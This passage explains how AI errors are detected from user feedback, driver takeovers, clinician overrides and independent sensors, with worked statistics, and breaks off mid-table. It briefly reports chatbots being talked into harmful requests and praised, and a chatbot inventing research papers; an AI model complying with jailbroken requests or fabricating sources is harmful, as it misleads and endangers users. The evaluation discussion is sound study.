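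Detecting feedback automatically is still difficult. The detector in the 2024 study was a language model given written descriptions of the five types of feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were real feedback, for a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. Some of its false alarms were debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked, then asked whether he could build it on his own computer. The detector labelled the second question a request for clarification, but the researcher considered it a new question.

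Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in about 109 conversations. Some came from the LMSYS collection, where many people were testing chatbots, and some from WildChat, where people used free access to ChatGPT for everyday tasks. More than half of the user messages later in a conversation contained feedback. Their detector, which used a newer model and worked examples, found only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, with a precision of 61%. It found 69% on short extracts in which the last message was always feedback. A developer who tests a detector only on such extracts will therefore overestimate how much feedback it finds in full conversations.

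These percentages measure how well a detector recognises feedback, not how well it recognises wrong answers. If users react to half of all wrong answers and the software finds 36% of those reactions, it detects only 18% of the wrong answers. Users may react to far fewer than half. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their data with a chatbot dataset from 2019, in which annotators had found 48 errors in 100 conversations but only 11 cases of feedback. Even if each case concerned a different error, over three quarters of the errors drew no explicit comment. The researchers think people comment more now because they expect more from chatbots and talk to them more naturally.

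### Does the content of feedback help?

If a complaint contains information about what was wrong with an answer, it should help a model write a better one. Liu and colleagues tested this on conversations in which users had complained. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to each original request, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They scored both with a *reward model*, which estimates how much people would like a text. In the LMSYS data, the answer written using the complaint scored higher in 48% of cases when the reward model was given both the request and the complaint, and in 19% when it was given only the request.

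They also trained two small models on the new answers and tested them on two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the grader. MT-Bench has 80 short tasks written by people for testing, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. The results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat conversations were:

| Training data | MT-Bench score | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|
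| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training with the complaints helped most on the short tasks and hurt performance on the complex ones. The other model, Mistral-7B, scored much lower on WildBench after training with the complaints (31.8) than after training on random requests (56.2). Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a noisy training signal. They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

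Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is largely at fault. They took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models, Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise the criticised answers, once with the feedback and once without. Another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then read the feedback and judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. In a separate comparison, the same judge chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

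| Result on real conversations | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions without feedback that resolved the issue | 70% | 26% |
| Revisions with feedback that resolved the issue | 89% | 53% |
| How often the judge preferred the corrected answer when only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

On this evidence, feedback helped both models fix answers, but the judge often did not prefer the corrected one. For the larger model, the judge preferred the uncorrected answer in 63% of the cases in the last row. The researchers found more style changes in revisions made without feedback, and they think the judge gives style too much weight.

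The results from real conversations are weak evidence, though, because a model also decided which revisions had resolved the issue. Annotators checked a sample of its decisions, and the researchers measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which the two sides agree and c is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here kappa was only 0.24. This can happen even when the two sides agree on most cases. If both call 80% of revisions successful, they will agree on 68% by chance, and an actual agreement of 76% gives a kappa of 0.25. But it means that an unknown number of the "corrected" answers in the table may not have been correct. The judge that scored resolution also saw the feedback, so it may have favoured revisions that echoed it.

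The researchers therefore ran a more controlled test with known errors. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model plant an error in a good answer, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. They did this in four ways for each question and generated feedback that explained how to fix the error. The automatic check agreed well with human judgments on these cases (κ = 0.81). The larger model fixed 86% of the planted errors without feedback and 96% with it. The smaller model fixed less than half without feedback and about 80% with it. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

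They then used the larger model to judge the smaller model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without feedback, but in only 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. A company that measures the value of user feedback by having a similar model judge whether the answers improved will therefore tend to undervalue feedback on errors that the model can't fix alone. Human judges would avoid this weakness, but the researchers found that people struggled to compare such long and technical answers.

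The two studies measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with planted errors support the claim that a complaint can contain information the model lacked. But the researchers revised individual answers and did not train a model, so they have not shown that training on feedback would improve a model on difficult requests.

Much of this value comes from the user's explanation. When the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, the larger model's success rate on planted errors rose by about 3 percentage points and the smaller model's by 10. With full feedback, the gains were 9 and 32 points. A company that reduces every reaction to "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" can still count failures, but it loses most of the help that feedback gives in fixing them.

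Many complaints also concern one person's wishes. A user may ask for a pasta recipe and add only afterwards that it should be vegan, so the first recipe was a reasonable answer even though it didn't meet the need. To exclude such cases, the researchers had a model decide whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It accepted only 47.9% of the feedback, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. A failure count that treats unstated or changed wishes as errors could therefore be about twice as high as it should be.

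### Errors that draw no reaction

To count the errors that users let pass without comment, researchers have to identify errors without relying on users' reactions. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, did this in 15 homes for four weeks. They put an Alexa speaker and a separate recorder in each home. A sensor detected the speaker's blue light, started the recorder, and kept it running for ten seconds after the light went out. This captured remarks and failed attempts to wake the speaker that Alexa's own logs often miss. The researchers reviewed 2,552 requests and found an error in 632, about one in four.

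Some of these errors occurred when users tried to fix an earlier one. Counting each chain of attempts as a single error leaves 346 errors. In 108 of them, or 31%, the user didn't try again. Users resolved 160 of the 346, 107 of them with only one retry.

A detector that relies on spoken objections would miss most of these errors. Not counting attempts to correct Alexa, participants reacted aloud to only 87 of the 632 errors (14%). They said "no" 27 times and interrupted Alexa 21 times. Attempts to recover were much more common, and participants reacted, tried again or did both after about 80% of breakdowns. Even a perfect detector of these responses could therefore catch only about 80% of breakdowns in this group. Its precision would also depend on how often people repeat themselves or say "no" after a correct response.

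How often people react depends on the type of error too. People reacted aloud to 40% of the times Alexa started up without being called and 18% of the times it misunderstood what they wanted. When it understood their words but didn't respond, nobody said anything. A team that relied on spoken reactions would find many of the accidental activations but none of the unanswered requests, which were almost four times as common.

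The participants were older adults, and most had never used a voice assistant, so younger or more experienced users may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about chatbots and found that reactions to bad answers differed with experience. Eleven of them used chatbots regularly for complex work such as coding and research. When an answer was bad, they often repeated the request, gave more detail, started a new conversation or switched to another chatbot. If time was short, they accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves, which the chatbot's log doesn't record. The five less experienced users were especially likely to give up, and some didn't know that they could tell the chatbot what was wrong.

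The researchers describe four barriers to useful feedback. When a chatbot's responses drift from the goal, users may stop trying to correct it. Users may be unable or unwilling to check whether an answer is true. They may recognise a problem, such as a badly arranged chart, but lack the words to explain it. They may also give too little information because a vague "try again" takes less effort. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and more detailed feedback when using an interface with aids designed to lower these barriers than when using ordinary ChatGPT.

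The difficulty of checking answers matters most for detecting errors, because users can't react to mistakes they don't notice. One participant said that when he asked for five research papers, the chatbot invented one or two, which he knew because he had checked. Another described his review of an answer as "more of a gut check", and a third sometimes copied answers without examining them when he was short of time. An invented paper with a believable title could easily go unnoticed in either case. User reactions are therefore more useful for detecting errors that are obvious to the user, such as the wrong song, than plausible errors about facts the user was trying to learn.

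Asking users for ratings doesn't solve the problem of who responds. Drawing on his experience building AI features at Microsoft, Henley (2024) writes in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild* that only a single-digit percentage of users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. He found their ratings biased and noisy.

Differences in how often users complain about errors can even reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 10% of requests from experts and 15% of requests from beginners. If experts complain about 60% of the errors and beginners about 20%, the company will receive complaints about 6% of experts' requests and 3% of beginners'. The chatbot will appear to serve beginners better, even though it gives them wrong answers more often. Auditing a sample of answers from each group would reveal this.

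### Signals that read backwards

A signal can rise when the product gets worse. Henley describes a Microsoft feature that suggested changes for users to accept or reject. People used it repeatedly soon after its release, which looked like success, but more detailed logs showed that they were accepting suggestions and immediately undoing them. They came back to the feature because the first attempt hadn't been good enough.

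A search engine can receive more queries because its results have become worse. Suppose users have 1,000 questions a day and need an average of 1.5 queries to answer each one, which makes 1,500 queries. If a bug worsens the results and users need two queries per question, the search engine receives 2,000 queries, a third more. Revenue may also rise, because users see more advertisements and may click on them when the ordinary results are useless. A manager who treats queries and revenue as signs of satisfaction would wrongly conclude that the results had improved. Queries per completed task would reveal the problem. The number of days on which people return would also reveal it, although users might take weeks to leave.

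Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the messages before positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users had persuaded a chatbot to answer a harmful request, then praised it for complying or to encourage it to continue. A model trained to treat this praise as a sign of good answers may learn to comply with harmful requests more often. In the home study, some participants thanked Alexa or said something kind after it made a mistake. They also said "Thank you" or "I got it" to silence a reminder, but Alexa often kept ringing because it needed a command such as "Stop". A program that looks for polite words would record the user as satisfied while the reminder was still ringing.

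The user's next actions can often show which interpretation is right. Henley recommends attaching a record to each accepted suggestion so that the software can track what happens to it. If the user deletes the text within seconds, the suggestion probably failed, and if the text survives with small edits, it was probably useful but imperfect. The software must be able to track the text while the user edits the document around it, and, as with the meeting minutes, this method misses corrections that users make in another program.

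## Reading reactions from drivers, clinicians and people near robots

People who supervise or work near a machine can often react before a wrong prediction does harm. A test driver takes the wheel of an automated car, a doctor prescribes a drug despite the software's warning, and a worker flinches when a robot arm reaches for the wrong part. Test drivers and doctors have a professional duty to notice mistakes, but they also react to correct outputs and let wrong ones pass, so their reactions aren't necessarily stronger evidence than a rephrased request to a chatbot.

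### What a takeover shows

Suppose Lena is the safety driver in a test of an automated car. The car approaches a cyclist, and Lena thinks it will pass too closely, so she takes the wheel and steers further out. Her intervention is a *takeover*. A *disengagement* is any switch from automated to manual driving, including one the car starts itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes automatic disengagements as cases where the system identifies a failure or is unsure what to do.

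Lena's takeover shows that she was uneasy. The car may have failed to detect the cyclist, or it may have detected him and planned to leave too little room. In both cases, she caught a wrong prediction. But the car may also have been about to move out half a second later than she would have, or she may have misjudged the gap. A log that contains only the takeover looks the same in all four cases.

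Because Lena intervened, nobody saw what the car would have done. Its internal records may show whether the software had detected the cyclist and which path it had planned. Engineers can also replay the scene in a simulator with the software in control, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves. They still have to find the prediction that caused the problem. A car that updates its predictions ten times a second makes 30 sets of them in the three seconds before a takeover, and the mistake could be in any set.

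### Disengagement rates in California

The best-known public figures on takeovers come from California. Since 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required firms that test automated cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* calculates rates for three firms from the same data:

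| Firm | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used these figures to argue that Nuro's technology wasn't ready for a planned robotaxi service. By the same reasoning, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's. Chance alone doesn't explain that difference. If disengagements occur independently, Zoox's count of 20 fits a long-run rate of roughly one every 40,000 to 100,000 miles, and Waymo's rate is well outside that range. But the DMV says it did not design the reports to compare companies.

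Firms' takeover rates are hard to compare, partly because firms drive in different places. Suppose two firms use identical software that leads to one takeover per 1,000 miles in a city centre and one per 20,000 miles in the suburbs. Each tests for 100,000 miles. The firm that does 80% of its driving in the centre will record 81 takeovers, or one every 1,235 miles. The firm that does 80% in the suburbs will record 24, or one every 4,167 miles, so its software will appear more than three times as good.

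Firms also count disengagements differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that some manufacturers leave out manual disengagements they consider unnecessary, and that the threshold for an automatic disengagement may change. A firm that tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure will record more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, although its testing is probably safer. Drivers also have a reason to wait if managers judge them by how often they take over.

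The reports exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states and cars that operate under a deployment permit. When a firm moves its most reliable service from testing to deployment, those miles no longer count toward its rate. A low count can also reflect a lack of testing. For 2017, Tesla reported no disengagements in California because it had not tested any vehicles there in autonomous mode, according to its letter to the DMV, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International.

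*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with data that regulators collect for monitoring. A count can be accurate and still not support a comparison. Before ranking two systems, an evaluator has to show that the recorded event reflects the ability in question, that both systems had similar opportunities to produce it, that they operated under similar conditions, and that both operators recorded it in the same way. The California figures meet none of these conditions reliably. A change within one firm is easier to interpret, but only if its routes and instructions to drivers stayed the same. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers.

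Takeovers aren't a direct measure of crashes either. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives 76 disengagements per million miles as the best rate of any manufacturer in California in 2019, and cites an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States in 2018. If 5% of those takeovers prevented a crash, the software alone would have caused 3.8 crashes per million miles, and if 20% did, 15.2. The software's estimated crash rate therefore depends almost entirely on the share of takeovers that prevented a crash, which the reports don't include.

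### What California's new rules measure

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with other measures. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these measures as system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Some provisions took effect at once and others follow in stages. A summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), adds that reporting duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

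California's DMV used to require firms to report every deactivation of the driving system, including routine and precautionary ones. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped this measure because it gave no meaningful insight into safety. Firms now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. Stakeholders had asked for this change to avoid overreporting.

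The new measure should produce fewer false alarms, but it probably misses more wrong predictions. If Lena's car plans to pass too close to a cyclist while all its components are working normally, the firm has to decide whether that was a "degradation". Some precautionary takeovers happen because a careful driver recognised a mistake early. And the measure still includes a system failure during testing only if the driver responds to it.

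Hard braking doesn't depend on a driver's judgement in the same way. The DMV's proposal defined it as a loss of at least 3 m/s of speed, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car's own instruments can record this identically for every firm. But the measure also flags some correct predictions, such as when a car rightly brakes hard for a child who runs into the road, and it misses some of the most dangerous wrong ones, such as when the car doesn't detect the child and never brakes.

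Counting crashes avoids most of this interpretation but takes far more driving. Lin and colleagues point out that demonstrating a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. They also discuss an analysis that compared the crashes of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Such an analysis needs mileage data from the operator, which has an interest in the result.

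### Comparing a model with a driver who cannot see its output

In *shadow execution*, a model runs in a car that a person is driving. It receives the live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but its commands don't reach the brakes or steering. Software then compares the model's proposed action with what the driver did. Tesla's letter describes this "shadow mode" as running in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars.

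Suppose the driver brakes at 4 m/s² while the model proposes 0.5 m/s². If the engineers have set the software to record differences above 2 m/s², it saves the sensor data from the surrounding seconds. A person or a more powerful program can later work out whether the driver's braking or the model's proposal was right. The two almost never match exactly, so a low threshold records thousands of harmless differences in style, while a high one misses cases where the model would have braked slightly too late.

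Developers can also compare predictions about surrounding objects, as well as the final action. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Tesla has written over 200 triggers, rules that detect discrepancies in the predicted position, speed or acceleration of these objects. The company uses the collected data to label new examples, retrain the network and test it before running it in shadow mode again.

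Shadow execution covers many more situations than test drives do, and no driver has to notice a mistake. Unlike in takeovers, drivers act without seeing the model's proposal, so it can't influence them. But drivers can be wrong too. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), an interview study, includes the objection that human behaviour is sometimes a poor guide for an automated car, because people speed and drive drunk. One participant suggested comparing the shadow function with the driving function already in use, which would remove human habits but could hide mistakes that both functions share.

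The comparison is also limited to the first moment of disagreement. If the driver overtakes a lorry and the model would have stayed behind it, both choices may be safe. But two seconds later the car is in the other lane, and the model is responding to a situation it would never have entered. Shadow execution therefore provides little evidence of how small errors would add up if the model were driving.

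### When doctors override an alert

Hospital software often warns a doctor who orders a drug that may interact with another or harm the patient's kidneys. If the doctor orders it anyway, the system records an *override*. Many of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than learned models, but in both cases it is unclear whether an override shows that the alert was wrong.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. In the other 158, the drug combinations put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

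A hospital that treated every override as proof of a bad alert would therefore have been wrong in about a third of these cases. Even an appropriate override doesn't prove that the alert was false, because the interaction may be real and the doctor may have a good reason to accept the risk, such as a plan for a nurse to monitor the patient.

The share also varies greatly with the type of alert. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about kidney function, and prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. The researchers examined 289 of these overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor or that doctors are ignoring good ones.

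Alerts that doctors don't override can also be clinically irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382, and only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 alerts that doctors didn't override, the other 154 were irrelevant. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected their alerts to be less relevant, so the figure doesn't apply to alerts in general.

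These studies all treat reviewers' judgements as the ground truth, and those judgements appear to predict harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study of dose alerts in which patients suffered 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. About 95% of the inappropriate overrides still had no recorded harm, so looking only at injuries would miss most of the inappropriate overrides.

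### Errors that doctors leave in AI drafts

Doctors' edits to machine-written text can reveal errors, as hosts' edits to meeting minutes do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a UC Davis Health pilot of a program that listens to a visit and writes the clinical note. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They found accidental omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%.

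The hospital also had the vendor's figures on edits. Across the notes with editing data, the median note had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no changes. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. This range probably reflects differences in writing habits and specialties as well as in the software's accuracy. For example, a doctor might rewrite every sentence of an accurate note in her own style. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of severity, because correcting a tenfold error in a dose may take only one keystroke.

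In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-written replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors known to the researchers, who then checked whether the physicians had removed them before "sending" the replies.

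Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 participants did not adequately address the errors. A program that flagged every edited draft would have caught 55% to 65% of the erroneous ones. But roughly half of the physicians who edited an erroneous draft left the error in place, so many of the flagged drafts would have been edited for some other reason. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

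The experiment was small, and the physicians may have taken less care than usual because the patients were fictitious. In a real clinic they would know some of the patients, which might help them spot a mistake, but they would also be interrupted more often.

An unused draft is also ambiguous. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. A developer who counted each unused draft as a wrong prediction would mostly be counting messages that nobody answered.

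### Involuntary reactions near robots

Takeovers, overrides and edits require someone to decide to act. A person may react before deciding, and a robot could use that reaction to stop sooner. Suppose a robot arm hands tools to a mechanic, Tomas, and picks up a hammer when he needs a wrench. He may frown, look from the hammer to the robot, or say "hm". A camera can record his face and gaze, and a microphone can record his voice.

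Electrodes on the scalp can pick up another reaction, called an *error-related potential*. This is a characteristic change in voltage from brain activity that occurs within a fraction of a second when people notice an error. It requires no movement, but it is small compared with the electrical noise from blinking and muscle activity, and Tomas would have to wear the electrodes at work.

To build a detector, researchers usually have a robot make errors at planned times while they record people's reactions. They cut the recordings into short pieces, use the planned times to label which pieces follow an error, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier learns how people react to errors the researchers thought of, and real errors may be less obvious.

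Researchers have to test the detector on people who were absent from its training data. Clips from one person's recording resemble each other. If researchers split them at random between the training and test data, the detector can learn how that person's face reacts to errors, and the result will overstate how well it works for a new user, who may smile at the same error or show no reaction. A short calibration session for each new user can help, but the robot then has to make deliberate mistakes before it can start work.

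Even a low false alarm rate is also a problem when monitoring is continuous. Suppose a detector checks Tomas's face once a second, the robot makes six errors an hour, and the detector catches five of them. With a false alarm rate of 2%, it will also fire about 72 times an hour when nothing is wrong, because Tomas frowns at a stiff bolt or laughs at a colleague's joke. Only 5 of its 77 alarms, or 6%, will be correct. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but it would delay the response by two seconds, and the robot may have finished the movement by then.

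A detector can use context to reduce false alarms, for instance by counting only reactions in the two seconds after the robot picks something up. It can also combine signals, since a frown together with a glance at the robot is better evidence than either alone. But if Tomas is looking the other way when the robot picks up the hammer, he won't react to it, so a sensor pointed at him won't help.

### Why a good system draws fewer reactions

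*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Because of this bias, a lack of reaction is only weak evidence that the output is correct, since the person may never have examined it. The experiment with drafted replies fits this pattern, but every physician in it worked from drafts. Without a comparison with replies that physicians wrote alone or with drafts by a human assistant, we can't tell how much of the problem the AI caused.

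Reliable software probably makes the problem worse. Medical Economics (2026), a commentary on AI-written notes, points out that 94.7% of the notes in the UC Davis pilot were free of serious errors, and argues that a tool that is nearly always right tempts people to stop checking. At that rate, about one note in nineteen contains a serious error, so a physician who reads every note carefully gets little reward for the effort.

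Some invented figures show what this does to the signal. Assume that people never object to a correct output, and compare an early version of a system with a later one:

| For every 1,000 outputs | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Share of wrong outputs that people catch | 80% | 20% |
| Reactions | 80 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs that nobody catches | 20 | 8 |
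| Chance that an output without a reaction is wrong | 2.2% | 0.8% |

An output that draws no reaction is more likely to be right with the later version, but mostly because the system is more accurate. The person's silence adds very little. Silence lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 2.2% with the early version, but only from 1% to 0.8% with the later one. A manager who tracks the number of reactions will also see a fortyfold improvement, even though wrong outputs have fallen tenfold and uncaught ones by only 60%.

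Similarly, if Lena's car improves until she takes over only once a month, a month without a takeover may mean that the car drove perfectly or that she stopped watching the road closely. Her employer can't tell which from the takeover count alone.

### Making silence more informative

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's output, as drivers do in shadow execution. A clinic could ask doctors to answer a small random sample of messages without a draft, then compare their replies with the software's drafts. This takes up the time the software was meant to save, so it is practical only for a sample. Two good replies can also differ in many harmless ways.

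A clinic can also measure how attentively its doctors check drafts by planting errors in them. Suppose it plants 50 errors and the doctors catch 15, or 30%. If they also catch six genuine errors in the same period, the true number of genuine errors is probably nearer 20 than six. The estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. The clinic also needs a dependable way to remove any planted errors that doctors miss before the replies reach patients. The experiment by Biro and colleagues shows that planted errors can reveal a lack of checking, but it did not test whether they make doctors check more carefully. The epocrates summary recommends training and automatic error detection, which the experiment didn't test either.

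Developers can also remove outputs that waste people's attention. The Harvard practices had already removed unimportant drug-interaction alerts, and prescribers still overrode 60% of the rest. In New York, better instructions to the language model raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%. Neither result shows that people caught more errors. Doctors who come to like the drafts might read them less critically.

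Recording whether someone could have reacted is often easier. A clinic can log how long a draft stayed open, and a car's camera can record whether the driver was looking at the road. If a doctor sends a 200-word reply after four seconds, the clinic can leave that draft out of the count. But a doctor can read every word of a plausible draft and still miss a wrong dose.

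## Checking a prediction against an independent sensor

People tend to check a system less carefully once it is usually right. A sensor works the same way no matter how rarely the model is wrong, and it can check every prediction within its range. Cheng and colleagues list comparison with another type of sensor as one of four indirect ways to detect errors in an image-interpreting network while it is running. The other three are comparing the network's output with physical laws, comparing it with earlier outputs, and monitoring the network's internal calculations. Only the extra sensor adds a separate observation of the scene.

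### Observing a physical effect

The pressure sensor in a train door is a simple example. While the doors close, the door controller compares the force on their edge with a fixed limit many times a second. If the force exceeds the limit, the controller reopens the doors regardless of the vision model's output, so the railway can replace the model without changing the check.

If the railway also wants to count the model's mistakes, it has to link each reopening to the prediction that started the doors closing. If the sensor registers a force two seconds after the doors began to move, the camera may by then have a clear view of the passenger's arm, and the model's latest output may be correct. The controller should therefore save the images from when the model made the earlier prediction. They may show that the passenger ran into the doorway afterwards, in which case the prediction was right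 when the model made it.

This check only detects mistakes where the model misses a person in the doorway. If the model reports a person in an empty doorway, the doors stay open and nothing presses on them. The railway would have to find those mistakes another way, for example by looking for doors that stay open unusually long. The signal also comes late, as it does for the train in a curve.

### Testing whether an object is there

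A *presence check* compares a model's list of objects with what another sensor detects at the same places. In cars, the other sensor is often *lidar*, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses and records each reflection as a point in space. If a camera model predicts free road where lidar returns a dense group of points a metre above the ground, the model has probably missed something. If the model predicts a car where lidar returns no points, the car may be a *ghost*, an object that doesn't exist.

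Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, describe a monitor that works in both directions. It divides the area around the car, 100 metres by 100 metres, into square cells half a metre wide. It discards lidar points that come from the road surface or from structures the car can pass under. Each remaining point raises the probability that its cell contains an obstacle. The monitor then takes the object list from the car's main perception system and draws each object's outline on the grid, with a margin for measurement error. It applies two rules:

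- An object is probably a ghost if every cell inside its outline has a probability below 0.8.
- A cell points to a missed object if its probability is above 0.8 and no outline covers it.

Suppose the list contains only a van 20 metres ahead. If one cell inside the van's outline has a probability of 0.95, the lidar data support the prediction of a van. If a cell 12 metres ahead has a probability of 0.9, the monitor reports a missed object because no outline covers that cell.

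Missing laser points are evidence against a detection only if the laser could have reached that place. A parked lorry blocks the pulses, so a pedestrian behind it returns no points even if a camera mounted elsewhere has detected her correctly. Engineers can exclude such places from the comparison, which prevents these false alarms but leaves detections there unchecked.

They can also exclude places that don't matter at the moment. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) compares camera and lidar objects only inside a zone around the vehicle. The zone's size depends on the vehicle's speed, steering and braking. Inside the zone, the two object lists must agree on each object's category, distance, width and height. The monitor ignores detections that are too old, because the sensors produce data at different rates.

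The researchers tested this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three laboratory scenes. When only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy outside the zone, the monitor correctly reported no inconsistency. When they put the dummy inside the zone, the monitor reported an inconsistency. When both cameras detected a traffic light inside the zone, it reported none. These three static scenes show that the logic works as intended, but they can't provide error rates. The two sources also used the same type of object-detection network, and the distances came from the lidar camera's measurements, so comparing the sources couldn't reveal an error in those measurements.

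### Comparing a predicted and a measured value

Even when both sources detect the same object, they may give different positions for it. The difference between a predicted and a measured value is called a *residual*. If a camera model estimates that a car is 40 metres ahead and lidar measures 42 metres, the residual is 2 metres. Whether that is large depends on how much the two values differ when nothing is wrong.

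Engineers can estimate this from tests in which they know the true distance. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.98 metres and the lidar's errors one of 0.2 metres. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the standard deviation of the difference is

σ = √(0.98² + 0.2²) = 1.0 metre.

A *residual check* divides the residual by this expected spread and squares the result:

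q = ((42 − 40)/1.0)² = 4.

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, q stays below 3.84 in 95% of comparisons and below 6.63 in 99%, as long as both sources are working properly. In metres, these limits are 1.96 and 2.57, so a difference of 2 metres triggers an alarm at the 95% limit but not at the 99% limit.

The 95% limit sets only the false alarm rate, at 5%. It doesn't mean that 95% of the alarms point to a real error.

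The expected spread has to fit the situation. For example, a camera model usually estimates short distances more accurately than long ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 metres for a car 80 metres away and 0.25 metres for a car 10 metres away. A residual of 2 metres then gives q = 0.25 for the distant car, which is unremarkable, but q = 64 for the nearby one. An engineer who used one average standard deviation for all distances would get too many false alarms for distant cars and miss serious errors for nearby ones.

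A system can also test several values together, for example by adding the squared residuals for an object's forward and sideways positions. If their errors are independent, the 95% limit for the sum is 5.99. Using 3.84 instead would cause false alarms in about 15% of comparisons.

### Why systems wait for repeated alarms

Like the detector that watched Tomas's face, a residual check that runs continuously produces many false alarms. At ten independent checks a second, a 5% false alarm rate produces a false alarm about every two seconds, and even the 99% limit produces one about every ten seconds. A car that braked each time would be useless, so most systems require *persistence*, meaning they act only when the disagreement continues.

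The table compares three rules for ten checks a second, assuming that the checks are independent, that each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that a real error triggers 80% of them.

| Rule for acting | Average time between false alarms | Real errors detected within five checks |
|---|---|---|
| A single alarm | 2 seconds | Over 99.9% |
| Three alarms in a row | 14 minutes | 72% |
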